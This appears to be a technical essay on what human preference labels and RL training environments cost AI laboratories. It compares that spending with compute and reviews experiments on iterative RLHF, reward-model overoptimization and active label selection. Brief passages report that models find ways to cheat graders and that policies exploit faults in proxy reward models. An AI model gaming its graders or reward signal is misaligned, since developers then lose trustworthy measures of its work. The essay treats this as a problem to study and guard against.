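Lambert puts a small contract for preference labels at about $500,000, with the labels delivered over six weeks. Data companies often discount the first batches to attract a customer, so later rounds can cost more than the first. They also favour customers who are well known or have large budgets. Buyers have to book labellers for mathematics or programming weeks ahead.

Experts cost far more than general labellers. In October 2026 recruiters advertised $400 an hour for attorneys, PYMNTS reported in *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). The laboratory pays more because the data company adds its own margin. Mercor pays its contractors about two-thirds of its revenue, according to a financial document obtained by The Information and cited in 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (2026). At that split, an attorney's hour would cost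 the laboratory about $600.

Laboratories also buy training environments, such as copies of shopping sites, and tasks to use in them. Around the start of 2026, Barber and Denain gathered prices for Epoch AI's newsletter from 18 people at environment companies and AI laboratories. Most tasks cost $200 to $2,000 each, including a grader. The grader may be a set of tests or a model that scores the work against a written rubric, so laboratories often buy rubrics as part of a task.

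In July 2026, SemiAnalysis analysts said the best software engineering tasks cost more than $10,000 each, according to 许 in *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*. That fits the earlier interviews, in which one founder called $20,000 rare but possible. The analysts' figure covers only the best tasks, so ordinary ones may cost less than $10,000.

| Item | Price | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between two short game clips | Under 1 cent | 2017 | Developers' estimate, at the US minimum wage |
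| Small contract for preference labels | About $500,000 | 2025–26 | Lambert's example |
| One hour of an attorney's time | $400 in pay | October 2026 | Advertised rate |
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 | By early 2026 | SemiAnalysis, cited by Barber and Denain |
| Close copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 | Early 2026 | One interviewee |
| Task with its grader | $200 to $2,000 | Early 2026 | Several interviewees |
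| Top software engineering task | Over $10,000 | July 2026 | Analysts' claim |

The task prices come from people in the trade, so they are the closest of these figures to what buyers actually paid, but none comes from a published invoice.

### What moves the price

The price of a judgment depends mainly on who makes it and how long it takes. Suppose comparing two answers takes five minutes and the data company keeps a third of the fee. A worker on the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour costs the laboratory 91 cents per label, and an attorney at $400 an hour costs $50. The $1 label in the earlier five-round example therefore implies pay close to the minimum wage. With attorneys, the same 250,000 labels would cost $12.5 million. Writing an answer takes longer than judging one, and an answer that took the attorney two hours to write would cost $1,200.

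Good software tasks are expensive partly because designing one can take an engineer a whole day, according to 许, and someone then has to check it. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that models find ways to cheat graders, and that making a grader robust takes many attempts. The interviewees found experts fairly easy to recruit but harder to manage, which included making sure they didn't hand the work to a language model.

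Two founders independently said that a laboratory pays four to five times as much for exclusive rights, which bar the seller from offering the same work to the laboratory's competitors. A task that costs $2,000 without exclusive rights would then cost $8,000 to $10,000 with them, which may explain some of the five-figure prices.

The environment's cost per task depends on how many tasks share it. If 300 tasks share a copy of an office product, a $300,000 copy adds $1,000 to the cost of each task and a $20,000 copy adds $67. But one researcher warned that many cheap copies have too many bugs to be useful.

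### The cost of a usable label

Developers don't use every label they buy. If they collect $k$ labels for each pair of answers at a price $p$ and keep a fraction $f$ of the pairs, each usable pair costs

$$\frac{kp}{f}$$

A hypothetical $500,000 contract supplies 50,000 single labels at $10 each, in six equal batches. Lambert expects developers to discard a larger share of the early batches, because the instructions and the workers' understanding of them are still changing. If the developer discards half of the first two batches and a tenth of the other four, 38,333 labels remain, at a cost of $13.04 each, 30% more than the contract price per label.

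Having several people label each pair raises the cost much further. Suppose three people label every pair at $10 a label, each independently picks the better answer 75% of the time, and the developer keeps only the pairs on which all three agree. They agree on 44% of pairs, so each usable pair takes 6.9 labels on average and costs $69. The agreed label is right 96% of the time. Keeping every pair and using the majority label would cost $30 per pair, with 84% accuracy.

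Usable pairs cost more in later rounds because the answers become harder to tell apart. If each labeller is right only 65% of the time, all three agree on 32% of pairs, and each usable pair costs $94 at the same hourly rate. Requiring all three to agree also discards many close comparisons, which may be the most useful ones for training an improved policy.

Lambert thinks laboratories have probably spent millions of dollars on preference datasets that never reached a final model. A team new to the work may not have its training and evaluation ready when labels start to arrive. By the last weeks of the contract, it can be paying for comparisons between answers from models it doesn't trust.

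A faulty task in a training environment wastes compute as well as its purchase price. Mechanize, a company that builds environments, estimates that reinforcement learning uses about $2,400 of compute per task, according to Barber and Denain. If half of a batch of $200 tasks are faulty and the developer discovers this only after training, each sound task has cost $5,200, including compute. If the tasks cost $2,000 each and a tenth are faulty, each sound task has cost about $4,900. At these illustrative fault rates, the more expensive tasks would be the better purchase.

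### What laboratories spend

Estimates of total spending are rough. Bloomberg reported that Scale AI, then one of the largest suppliers, had revenue of about $870 million in 2024, while Kourabi and Patel put it above $1.4 billion. For 2025, the feature article *Feeding the machine* puts all laboratories' spending on data at more than $10 billion, citing investors and industry insiders. About five companies accounted for most of it. According to the article, no good statistics exist.

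许 reports that SemiAnalysis expected the leading laboratories' combined 2026 budgets for reinforcement learning environment data to be far above $10 billion. This claim is stronger than the previous one because it covers only that kind of data. If both estimates are right, total spending on data in 2026 is higher still.

Mercor's accounts give these claims some support. Its revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, and 91% of it came from companies that build foundation models, according to 茄子. By June its annualized revenue was $2 billion. If the share was the same, model developers were paying this one supplier about $1.8 billion a year. A total of $10 billion is plausible once several other large suppliers, many startups and the laboratories' own data teams are included.

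Figures for individual laboratories suggest lower spending. Anthropic discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the year from September 2025, according to a report by The Information that Barber and Denain cite. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* relays a forecast that OpenAI would spend $500 million on training data in one year, and reports that the company expected to spend less later. If five companies shared $10 billion, they would average $2 billion each. Either OpenAI has since spent far more than it planned, or the industry estimate is too high or covers more kinds of data.

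### Whether human data costs more than compute

The best-known argument that labelling costs more than compute is Zhu and Kang's *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* (2025). It compares the main data-labelling companies' total revenue in 2024 with the cost of the compute used to train six leading models released that year, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. By this measure, labelling cost 3.1 times as much as compute.

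The comparison is uneven because the revenues cover labels for every customer, experiment and discarded model, while the compute covers only the final runs of six models. Zhu and Kang acknowledge that they left out the compute for research and development. TechSpot reports that OpenAI spent $7.81 billion on research and development in 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's research compute came to about $5 billion. If the research and development total includes data purchases, they came to at most about $2.8 billion, less than OpenAI spent on research compute.

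Zhu and Kang also report that labelling costs grew 88-fold from 2023 to 2024, while compute costs grew 1.3-fold. They attribute most of the 88-fold figure to Mercor, whose annualized revenue had grown from $1 million to $100 million. Mercor was too small to have that effect on a total that included Scale AI's $870 million, so the figure is more likely an average of company growth rates than growth in total spending.

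More recent figures don't show spending on data growing faster than spending on compute. Mercor earned more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure also passed its 2025 total. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports Anthropic's spending for the first half of 2026, and Kanchwala's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan* gives $7.33 billion for 2025. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the 2023 figure at $433 million.

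| Year | Human data | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Scale AI's revenue: $0.87 to $1.4 billion | OpenAI, research: about $5 billion |
| 2025 | All laboratories: over $10 billion | OpenAI, research: about $9 billion; Anthropic, training: $4.1 billion |
| 2026 | All laboratories, environments only: far above $10 billion | OpenAI, training: $32 billion planned; Anthropic, all uses: $18.8 billion in nine months |

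Across a leading laboratory's whole budget, compute costs more than human data. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together spent about $13 billion on research and training compute, more than the rough estimate for the whole industry's data. OpenAI alone plans to spend about $30 billion on training in 2026, according to The Decoder. The Anthropic figure for 2025 comes from Epoch AI, which treats the company's reported training costs as research compute. Sacra's *Anthropic* gives the nine-month total, which includes the cost of serving customers.

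Labels usually cost more than the compute for preference training, not counting pretraining, as they already did for the Atari agents of 2017. Meta didn't disclose what it paid for Llama 2's 1.4 million labels, but they would have cost $1.4 million at $1 each and $14 million at $10 each. At $2 per GPU-hour, pretraining the 70-billion-parameter model would have cost $3.4 million, so the labels cost more than pretraining if their price was above $2.43 each. A PPO run that used 1% as many GPU-hours would have cost $34,400, which is less than the labels would have cost at any price above 2.4 cents each. The same comparison isn't possible for Llama 3 because Meta didn't publish a label count.

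Data can also cost more than compute when small models are trained on expert data. Zhu and Kang give the examples of MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model that used about $500,000 of compute and 140,000 training samples, and SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries and used $360 of compute and 600 samples. At an assumed $100 per sample, the data would have cost 28 times as much as the compute for MiniMax-M1 and 167 times as much for SkyRL-SQL. But that assumption applies only if people wrote or labelled the samples. A developer who took existing problems or had another model produce them could pay less than $3.57 per sample for MiniMax-M1 or 60 cents for SkyRL-SQL, and below those prices the data would cost less than the compute.

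For reinforcement learning with environments, Mechanize estimates that training on a task takes $2,400 of compute. A task that costs $200 to $2,000 to buy is cheaper than that compute, but a $10,000 task costs about four times as much.

As tasks require rarer experts, both the hourly rate and the hours per task rise, which tends to raise human data's share of the total cost. But difficult tasks also tend to need longer rollouts, which raises the compute cost per task. The developer pays for a task once and can reuse it in later rounds or for later models, but each use requires new compute. At $2,400 per use, total compute spending passes a $10,000 purchase price on the fifth use. Many tasks won't be used that many times, because a model learns little from a task once it nearly always succeeds. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested dropping tasks at a success rate of around 70%.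 The faster models improve, the sooner a laboratory has to buy harder tasks.

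## Experiments on the number of rounds and the division of labels among them

Labels usually cost more than the compute for training on them, so a developer with a fixed labelling budget has to decide how many batches of labels to buy. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta never trained the same large model both with a single batch and with several. Smaller experiments come closer to answering the question. Nearly all of them save money by replacing the labellers with a "gold" reward model, whose scores are treated as the truth. A second reward model, the proxy, learns from the gold model's labels, and the policy trains on the proxy's scores. Researchers can then measure at any point how far the proxy's scores have diverged from the gold model's. Most of these experiments use everyday instructions, so their scores measure a mixture of conduct and skill.

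### How far one batch of labels can go

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) followed the InstructGPT set-up with a gold reward model of 6 billion parameters, proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion, and a policy of 1.2 billion. During training, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Lambert describes the same pattern as recurring in RLHF runs, with evaluations in place of the gold score.

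The gold score follows a simple formula. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting one. For reinforcement learning,

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

and for rejection sampling from $n$ answers, also called best-of-$n$, $R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)$. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, then found that it held up to $n=60{,}000$.

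In the reinforcement learning formula, the gold score peaks at a distance of $d^*=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, where it equals $\beta d^*$. It falls back to zero at $e$ (about 2.7) times that distance. Without a KL penalty, the divergence grows roughly as the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ is roughly proportional to the number of steps.

With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.4$, values chosen only for illustration, the gold score peaks at 1.79 when $d$ is 4.5. It has already reached 1.68 two-thirds of the way there, so the last third of the training adds only 6% of the total. Training twice as long as the peak requires loses almost 40% of the gain. If new labels lower $\beta$ to 0.35, the peak rises to 2.24, which further training on the old proxy could not reach.

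Whether the last third is worth running depends on how much its compute costs. In the earlier five-round example with 1,000-token rollouts, training the policy costs about $1,300 a round, so the last third costs about $430. The next batch of labels costs $50,000, so the developer should clearly train to the peak before buying it. With 32,000-token rollouts and realistic generation speeds, the last third costs about $28,000. That would pay for more than half of the next batch, so it may be better to stop early and buy labels.

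Gao and colleagues found that training the proxy for four passes instead of one left the gold score unchanged, whereas one pass over four times as many labels raised it substantially. If the same holds in the five-round example, going through the labels five times would waste about $4,800. Adding a KL penalty acted like stopping early and didn't improve the gold score at any given divergence, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

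Proxy reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Splitting a small labelling budget into many rounds could therefore leave the early rounds with nearly useless reward models.

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it overoptimizes in much the same way as reinforcement learning does. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Dropping the reward model therefore saves compute, but there is still reason to buy fresh labels.

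More rounds may not remove every kind of error. Gao and colleagues predict in *scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, a forum post about their paper, that repeated rounds will reduce "extremal" errors but not "regressional" ones. An extremal error arises when the policy writes answers unlike any that the proxy learned from, and new labels on those answers correct it. A regressional error comes from noise in the proxy's scores. If the noise has a third of the variance of the true reward, in the simplest case only three-quarters of any gain in the proxy score is a gain in true reward. Another round with an equally noisy proxy would have the same shortfall.

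### Four rounds with three design choices

Wolf and colleagues tested four rounds of training and feedback, using a policy with 410 million parameters, proxies with 70 or 160 million, and a gold model with 7 billion. In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the gold model labelled them. The researchers then trained a new proxy, followed by a policy, using 6,000 steps of PPO for the policy. They ran nearly every setting with eight random seeds.

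They varied which labels to keep, which reward model to use and where to restart the policy.

**Which labels to keep.** Training each proxy on all the labels collected so far worked best. Using a fixed-size sample from all the rounds came second, slightly ahead of using only the newest labels. All three options required the same 4,000 labels, so pooling improved the results without more labelling, though it required some extra training. By the $6R$ rule, the pooled proxies needed only minutes of computation in a run of about 35 hours on one A100, an older Nvidia chip. In the five-round example, pooling added only about $800 to a labelling bill of $250,000.

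In the version with only the newest labels, each round trained the proxy on 1,000 labels and restarted the policy from the same fine-tuned model, so the first and fourth rounds differed mainly in which policy had written the labelled answers. The gold score collapsed below zero in the first round once the KL divergence passed about 200, but stayed positive in the fourth. Labelling answers from a more recent policy therefore helped, even though each proxy trained on the same number of labels.

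The pooled version mixes that benefit with that of a larger dataset. A batch of 1,000 is also below the 2,000-label minimum that Gao and colleagues found, though their models were different. Some of the early improvement may have come from passing that minimum, which one larger batch would also have done.

**Which reward model to use.** The researchers compared using the newest proxy alone with using the average score of all the proxies so far, their lowest score, or a single model made by averaging their parameters. With 70-million-parameter proxies, averaging the scores was not significantly better than using the newest proxy alone. With 160 million parameters, using the average or lowest score worked much better and came close to the pooled version by the fourth round.

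Using several proxies avoids retraining on old labels, but every rollout then needs several scores. In the five-round example, this would add $1.12\times10^{21}$ FLOP, more than twice the compute needed for pooling, and all five reward models would have to fit in memory. Averaging the parameters produces a single model, which avoids the extra scoring and memory. At large scale, pooling seems the better choice unless there are few rollouts.

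Restarting the policy from the fine-tuned model in every round was the most robust option. Policies that continued from the previous round never recovered from overoptimizing in the second round, and their average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. A compromise, starting each round partway between the previous round's initial and final policies, improved steadily but didn't catch up with restarting from the fine-tuned model, and its worst runs still didn't recover.

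Restarting discards the policy's earlier training, which is usually the largest use of compute. Continuing to train the existing policy saved no compute in this experiment, because every option used 6,000 steps per round. It would save compute only if an already trained policy needed fewer steps.

Gains shrank after about three rounds for most methods, because the proxy's scores already closely matched the gold model's on the policy's answers. A little overoptimization remained after the fourth round under every design, as the forum post's prediction would suggest, but four rounds are too few to show that it would have persisted.

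### Whether to buy labels early or late

In *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) studied how to divide the labels among rounds. They trained Llama 3 8B with DPO, using labels from a small preference model called PairRM. After initial training on an existing dataset, Llama went through three further rounds.

In each round, the policy wrote eight answers per instruction, which make 28 possible pairs. For each instruction, the researchers chose the pair with the smallest margin, which is the difference between the two answers' values of $h(y)$, the reward implied by DPO. They then labelled the pairs for only the half of the instructions with the smallest margins, where the model is least certain which answer is better.

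With 5,000 labels per round, this selection improved the model in all three rounds. Randomly chosen pairs produced moderate gains in the first one or two rounds, but the model then got worse. Three rounds of selected pairs also beat a single round that used all 30,000 instructions and at least as many labels. This is the most direct evidence here that several rounds can beat one, but the result depends on how the pairs are selected.

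The selection needs 16 answers for every labelled pair instead of two. For a 70-billion-parameter policy and 1,000-token answers, generating the answers and running the reference model over them costs about a cent per label at pretraining speed, and a few cents at the slower speeds typical of generation. Human labelling might add a larger cost, because people are likely to take longer over close comparisons and to disagree about them more often. Yang and colleagues assume that every pair costs the same to label.

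The researchers compared schedules by dividing 30,000 instructions among the three rounds in different ways. The table shows the percentage of answers that beat GPT-4's, as judged by PairRM and by GPT-4.

| Instructions per round | Judged by PairRM | Judged by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000, then 10,000, then 15,000 | 19.06 | 12.05 |
| 10,000 each time | 19.57 | 13.11 |
| 15,000, then 10,000, then 5,000 | 19.41 | 13.49 |

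Yang and colleagues recommend putting more of the budget into the early rounds, since a better early policy produces better answers to label in later rounds. The evidence for this is thin. The two judges rank different schedules first, and the gap between the even and early-heavy schedules is less than half a point under either judge. The test has 805 prompts, so a score near 13% has a standard error of about one point. Both judges rank the late-heavy schedule last, which is a weak reason to avoid it.

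When humans do the labelling, developers have a reason to collect fewer labels in the early rounds, because they expect to discard more of those labels than later ones. Splitting the labels evenly across rounds is a reasonable default.

### Gains from three and four rounds in larger models

Dong and colleagues published an open recipe for repeated DPO on Llama 3 8B. Each of its three rounds used 20,000 prompts and 16 answers per prompt. An 8-billion-parameter reward model, trained on public preference data, ranked the answers to each prompt, and the policy trained on the best and worst.

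On AlpacaEval 2, a chat test that corrects for answer length, the fine-tuned model scored 10.2. The same model scored 22.5 after ordinary offline DPO and 31.3 after three rounds. The three rounds added an average of 7 points each to the fine-tuned model's score, but these figures don't show whether the later rounds added less. On tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge, the three-round model stayed within about two points of the offline one, so the extra rounds mainly improved chat answers.

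The gap of 8.8 points between three rounds and offline DPO may not be due to the rounds alone, because the pairs used for offline DPO usually contain other models' answers. The choice of reward model mattered more than the number of rounds. When Dong and colleagues ran the repeated procedure with a different reward model, UltraRM-13B, it scored 20.7, below offline DPO. Adding a penalty for long answers to the original reward model raised the score from 31.3 to 38.1, but lowered the score on Arena-Hard, another chat test, from 29.1 to 22.1.

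Much of the compute went into answers that the policy never trained on. Generating and scoring 16 answers takes $64N$ FLOP per token of answer length if the reward model is as large as the policy. Two DPO passes over the chosen pair take $32N$, including the reference model's compute. Each round therefore used about twice as much compute for generation and scoring as for training.

Dong and colleagues continued from the previous policy instead of restarting, and report that this halved the training time with no loss of performance. This matches the earlier formula for retraining growth, which gives a factor of two for three rounds. Their result seems to contradict the failures that Wolf and colleagues saw. One likely reason for the difference is that Dong and colleagues kept the original fine-tuned model as the reference throughout, which holds the policy near its starting point. Their reward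 model was also more than 50 times as large as Wolf and colleagues' proxies, and they used DPO instead of PPO. Continuing from the previous policy may be safe only when the reward model is strong and the reference is fixed.

In *Iterative Policy Optimization*, Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2026) report the gains from each round of training in a negotiation experiment. They study what they call the batch-online setting, in which a developer deploys a model, collects a batch of conversations, retrains the model and deploys it again. They trained Qwen2.5 7B to bargain with a fixed copy of itself in six games, so their results concern bargaining skill. Each round used 400 conversations. They trained a value model to predict the eventual payoff from each message, and used its predictions to train the policy with GRPO.

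The table shows the percentage of conversations that ended in agreement, before training and after each round. The last row is the unweighted average of the six rows above it.

| Game | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling an item | 82.5 | 98.4 | 97.7 | 99.0 | 97.8 |
| Splitting money | 94.0 | 98.8 | 99.3 | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Dividing objects | 81.2 | 86.6 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 87.3 |
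| Dividing camping supplies | 66.2 | 65.9 | 72.2 | 73.7 | 75.5 |
| Job offer | 84.0 | 91.2 | 94.3 | 95.2 | 97.8 |
| Joint project | 81.2 | 97.0 | 96.2 | 96.4 | 95.6 |
| Average | 81.5 | 89.7 | 91.3 | 91.8 | 92.2 |

On average, the first round produced about three-quarters of the total gain, partly because agreement in several games was soon close to 100% and couldn't rise much further. The camping game, which started lowest, improved only from the second round onwards. The best number of rounds therefore depends on how much room for improvement is left, and a developer can't infer it from another task.

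Another round can also make a model worse. In the joint-project game, the payoff on new scenarios was 0.48 before training, 0.65 for the version that had done best during training, and 0.51 after the fourth round. A developer who always released the latest version would have lost most of the gain. Keeping every version and choosing the best one afterwards requires little beyond storage and evaluation.

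Jiang and colleagues retrained the value model each round on only the newest conversations, so the compute needed for retraining didn't grow. They had good reason not to pool data across rounds, because the payoff from a message depends on what the policy will write later in the conversation, and older conversations reflect earlier versions of the policy. Pooling suits ordinary RLHF because a preference label compares two finished answers and remains valid whichever model wrote them.

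Four rounds took between 6 and 54 A100-hours, depending on the game. Collecting each batch from real users would take days or weeks, so the wait would be the main drawback of another round.

### Small models and simulated labellers

All these experiments used models far smaller than those leading laboratories train, and none used human labellers. The formula for overoptimization has some support across model sizes. Gao and colleagues found that a 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but peaked at almost the same KL divergence. However, two sizes that differ by a factor of five are a weak basis for predicting the behaviour of a model hundreds of times larger. Larger reward models also overoptimize less, so a laboratory with a strong reward model might gain more from its first round and have less need for a fourth.

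Experiments with simulated labellers could overstate or understate the value of later rounds with people. A gold model always gives the same verdict on the same pair, but Anthropic found with its weekly models that human comparisons become less predictable as answers improve. Later rounds with people may therefore add less than the simulations suggest. However, a gold model is a single fixed network, which a similar network can learn to imitate quickly. People's preferences are more varied, so a proxy might still be learning from them long after the third round.

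A gold model also has faults, and a policy that exploits them appears to improve. Yang and colleagues used GPT-4 as a second judge to guard against this, while Wolf and colleagues relied on the gold model alone.

Fresh labels help when the policy has moved far from the answers labelled before, and this is the finding most likely to carry over to other settings. It appears in the simulations and agrees with the theory of coverage and with Anthropic's comparison of two datasets of equal size. The plateau after three rounds is much less certain to hold generally, because Wolf and colleagues had bought only 3,000 labels by then, fewer than Anthropic collected in a typical week.

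None of these studies varied the number of rounds over a wide range while holding the number of labels fixed. At small scale, that experiment would take little compute. Wolf and colleagues' set-up used about 9 A100-hours per round for training and 4.5 for scoring the results. Splitting 16,000 labels into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 rounds would take 31 rounds in all, or about 3,300 A100-hours with eight random seeds. If the policy restarted from the same model each round, every final policy would get the same amount of training, and only the labels behind its reward model would differ. Repeating the experiment with human labellers would be much slower, since the longest schedule would take 16 weeks at one batch a week.

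## Experiments on getting more from each human label

Buying labels in several rounds keeps the comparisons close to the policy's current outputs, which improves coverage. A developer can also try to learn more from each label by choosing which answers people compare, or by having a model do most of the labelling and people correct it. Reported savings range from none to more than tenfold. Most of these experiments used a model or an existing dataset in place of human labellers, and the prompts usually mix conduct and skill.

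### Google DeepMind's four algorithms

Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model in four ways:

- In offline RLHF, the starting policy writes all the answers for labelling before any training begins.
- Periodic RLHF is the procedure described earlier, in which both models start over after every 25,600 labels.
- In online RLHF, both models update after every 64 labels and never start over. The policy writes 16 answers to each prompt, and the labeller compares two of them, picked at random.
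- Information-directed exploration is online RLHF with one change: the labeller sees the two answers whose comparison should be most informative.

The researchers measured how often each trained policy beat the starting one on 1,000 new prompts. With fewer than 20,000 labels, information-directed exploration did as well as offline RLHF did with 200,000. Online RLHF with random pairs also did much better than offline RLHF, so the choice of pairs accounts for only part of the reduction in labels.

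Three devices made this possible. The first is a small positive nudge, which keeps online training from collapsing. The reward model estimates the probability $p$ that one of the policy's answers beats another, and training changes the first answer's probability in proportion to

$$p-\tfrac12+\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is the nudge. Suppose $p$ is 0.6 for the better answer and $\epsilon$ is 0.02. The better answer then gets a push of +0.12 and the worse one −0.08, so on balance training strengthens what the policy already writes. With $\epsilon$ at zero, the policy improved for a while and then rapidly got worse. A lower learning rate delayed the collapse, but the resulting policy was weaker than with the nudge.

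The second technique is a reward model that estimates its own uncertainty. It adds 100 pairs of small networks on top of the main network, which increases the number of parameters by less than 5%. One network in each pair keeps its random initial parameters, the other trains on the labels, and the pair's prediction is the sum of their outputs. The trained networks learn to offset the random ones on familiar kinds of comparison, so the 100 predictions agree there but still differ on unfamiliar kinds.

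The third method uses this disagreement to choose pairs. Sixteen answers make 120 pairs, and the labeller is given the pair on which the 100 predictions vary most. If all 100 predictions give the first answer a 50% chance of winning, they agree that the pair is a toss-up, and a label adds little. If half of them give it a 90% chance and half give it 10%, the label is evidence against one of the two groups. For a prompt about the sentiment of a comment, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

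### What the tenfold saving costs in compute

Information-directed exploration needs far more answers per label than offline RLHF. For each labelled prompt, the policy also writes 16 answers to a second, unlabelled prompt and trains on them. The table shows the estimated compute per label, for each token of answer length, when the policy and reward model each have $N$ parameters.

| Step | Offline | Information-directed |
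|---|---|---|
| Writing answers | $8N$ | $64N$ |
| Scoring answers | $4N$ | $96N$ |
| Training the reward model | $12N$ | $12N$ |
| Training the policy | $16N$ | $64N$ |
| Total | $40N$ | $236N$ |

Each label therefore takes about six times as much compute. With a 9-billion-parameter policy and 1,000-token answers, the extra compute costs about a third of a cent per label at the H100 price used earlier, and it removes the need for nine more labels. Because the method needs only a tenth as many labels, its total compute is about 40% lower than that of offline RLHF with 200,000 labels.

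That comparison assumes the offline policy trains on all 200,000 prompts, but a developer might stop sooner. A stricter test counts all the compute used by information-directed exploration and none of the compute used by offline RLHF. For a 70-billion-parameter policy, the compute for 20,000 labels would cost about $630, so information-directed exploration would save money if labels cost more than 0.35 cents each. With 32,000-token answers and generation at a quarter of the usual speed, the threshold rises to about 26 cents. Both thresholds are below the $1 assumed earlier for an ordinary label.

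Waiting for labels is a bigger obstacle. The 20,000 labels come in 313 batches, and each batch must be complete before the next update. If 64 people worked at once and took five minutes per comparison, labelling would take 26 hours. If a contractor delivered one batch a week, it would take six years. The method therefore requires labellers on call, who may charge more.

### How far to trust the result

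A simulator, rather than people, produced every label in this experiment. It scored each answer with a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, used the Bradley-Terry formula to turn the two scores into a probability, and drew the label at random from that probability. Asghari and colleagues argue that this reward model is much larger than the policy, so its choices are complex enough for the results to carry over to people. But the labels followed exactly the formula assumed by the reward model being trained, and people's choices may not. The simulator also determined the final win rates, so they may include gains from exploiting its faults.

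The saving also looks large because the baseline, offline RLHF, was the weakest of the four algorithms. Anthropic was already updating its models weekly in 2022, and a developer who does something similar would save less than tenfold by switching.

The paper's best-known figure, a 1,000-fold saving at a million labels, is an extrapolation. The researchers fitted the win rate after $n$ labels with

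$$w(n)=1-\tfrac12\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

using separate constants $a$ and $b$ for each method. For the saving to grow from 10-fold at 20,000 labels to 1,000-fold at a million, $b$ has to be about 2.2 times as large for information-directed exploration as for offline RLHF. The two curves also have to keep their shape well beyond the data. The comparison requires predicting what offline RLHF would do with a billion labels, 5,000 times as many as anyone gave it. Only the tenfold saving is a measurement.

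### Having people correct a model's labels

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) uses what it calls targeted human feedback. GPT-4o first labels every pair of responses, and a reward model is trained on those labels. The pairs are then ranked by how strongly the reward model's scores agree with GPT-4o's labels. GPT-4o was usually right about the pairs at the top. Near the bottom, the scores conflict with the labels, often because GPT-4o made a mistake. The procedure automatically reverses the labels at the very bottom, and people label the doubtful pairs just above them.

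The next reward model trains on the human labels and the top-ranked pairs, and the process repeats. Each human label appears several times in the training data so that the far more numerous model labels don't outweigh it. After five rounds on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, HH-RLHF, the full method predicted 87.7% of human choices. Without repeating the human labels and filtering the pairs, it predicted 75.8%, about the same as with no human labels.

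In the main experiment, human labels for 6% of HH-RLHF raised accuracy from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6%. On TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit post summaries, human labels for 7% of the data raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. The researchers then used the resulting reward model to label each full dataset and trained policies with DPO. The table shows how often each policy beat the fine-tuned model it started from, as judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

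| Source of labels | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with people labelling random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with people labelling doubtful pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Targeted labels beat a fully human-labelled dataset, which Xu and colleagues attribute to filtering out noisy labels. Collecting the human labels in several batches gave up to 4.2 points more accuracy than collecting them all at once. Smaller batches brought no clear further benefit, so the researchers recommend about two batches. Two would fit an ordinary labelling contract, unlike the 313 in Google DeepMind's method.

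Using 6% of the labels cuts the cost of human labelling by a factor of 17 if every comparison costs the same. Doubtful pairs probably take longer to judge, but they would have to cost 17 times as much as ordinary pairs to cancel the saving.

A more serious doubt is whether ordinary annotators would be as consistent as the labels in this experiment. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (Galatolo and Beloucif, 2026) puts agreement between annotators on HH-RLHF at about 63%. At that rate, even a perfect model could predict at most 76% of one person's choices, so the 89.6% in this experiment implies much more consistent labels. With ordinary annotators, the corrections would contain more mistakes, and repeating the corrections in the training data would give those mistakes more weight.

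### Choosing which pairs to label

In active selection, the policy writes many more answers than people will compare, and a formula picks which pairs to label. *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with DPO on two models of about 0.8 billion parameters. One completed film reviews in a positive tone, and the other summarized Reddit posts. GPT-4 supplied the labels in batches of 128. The researchers chose the pairs with the largest difference in $h(y)$, the reward implied by DPO. They reasoned that the model learns most when it is confident about a pair and turns out to be wrong.

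On reviews, 512 selected labels gave a win rate of 87%, about the same as 768 random ones, a saving of about a third. On summaries, 256 selected labels matched 512 random ones at 56%, but the saving is unclear because random selection had gained only one percentage point between 256 and 512 labels, less than the uncertainty in the measurements. The policy generated between 32 and 63 answers for every label, and the researchers retrained it from scratch after each batch.

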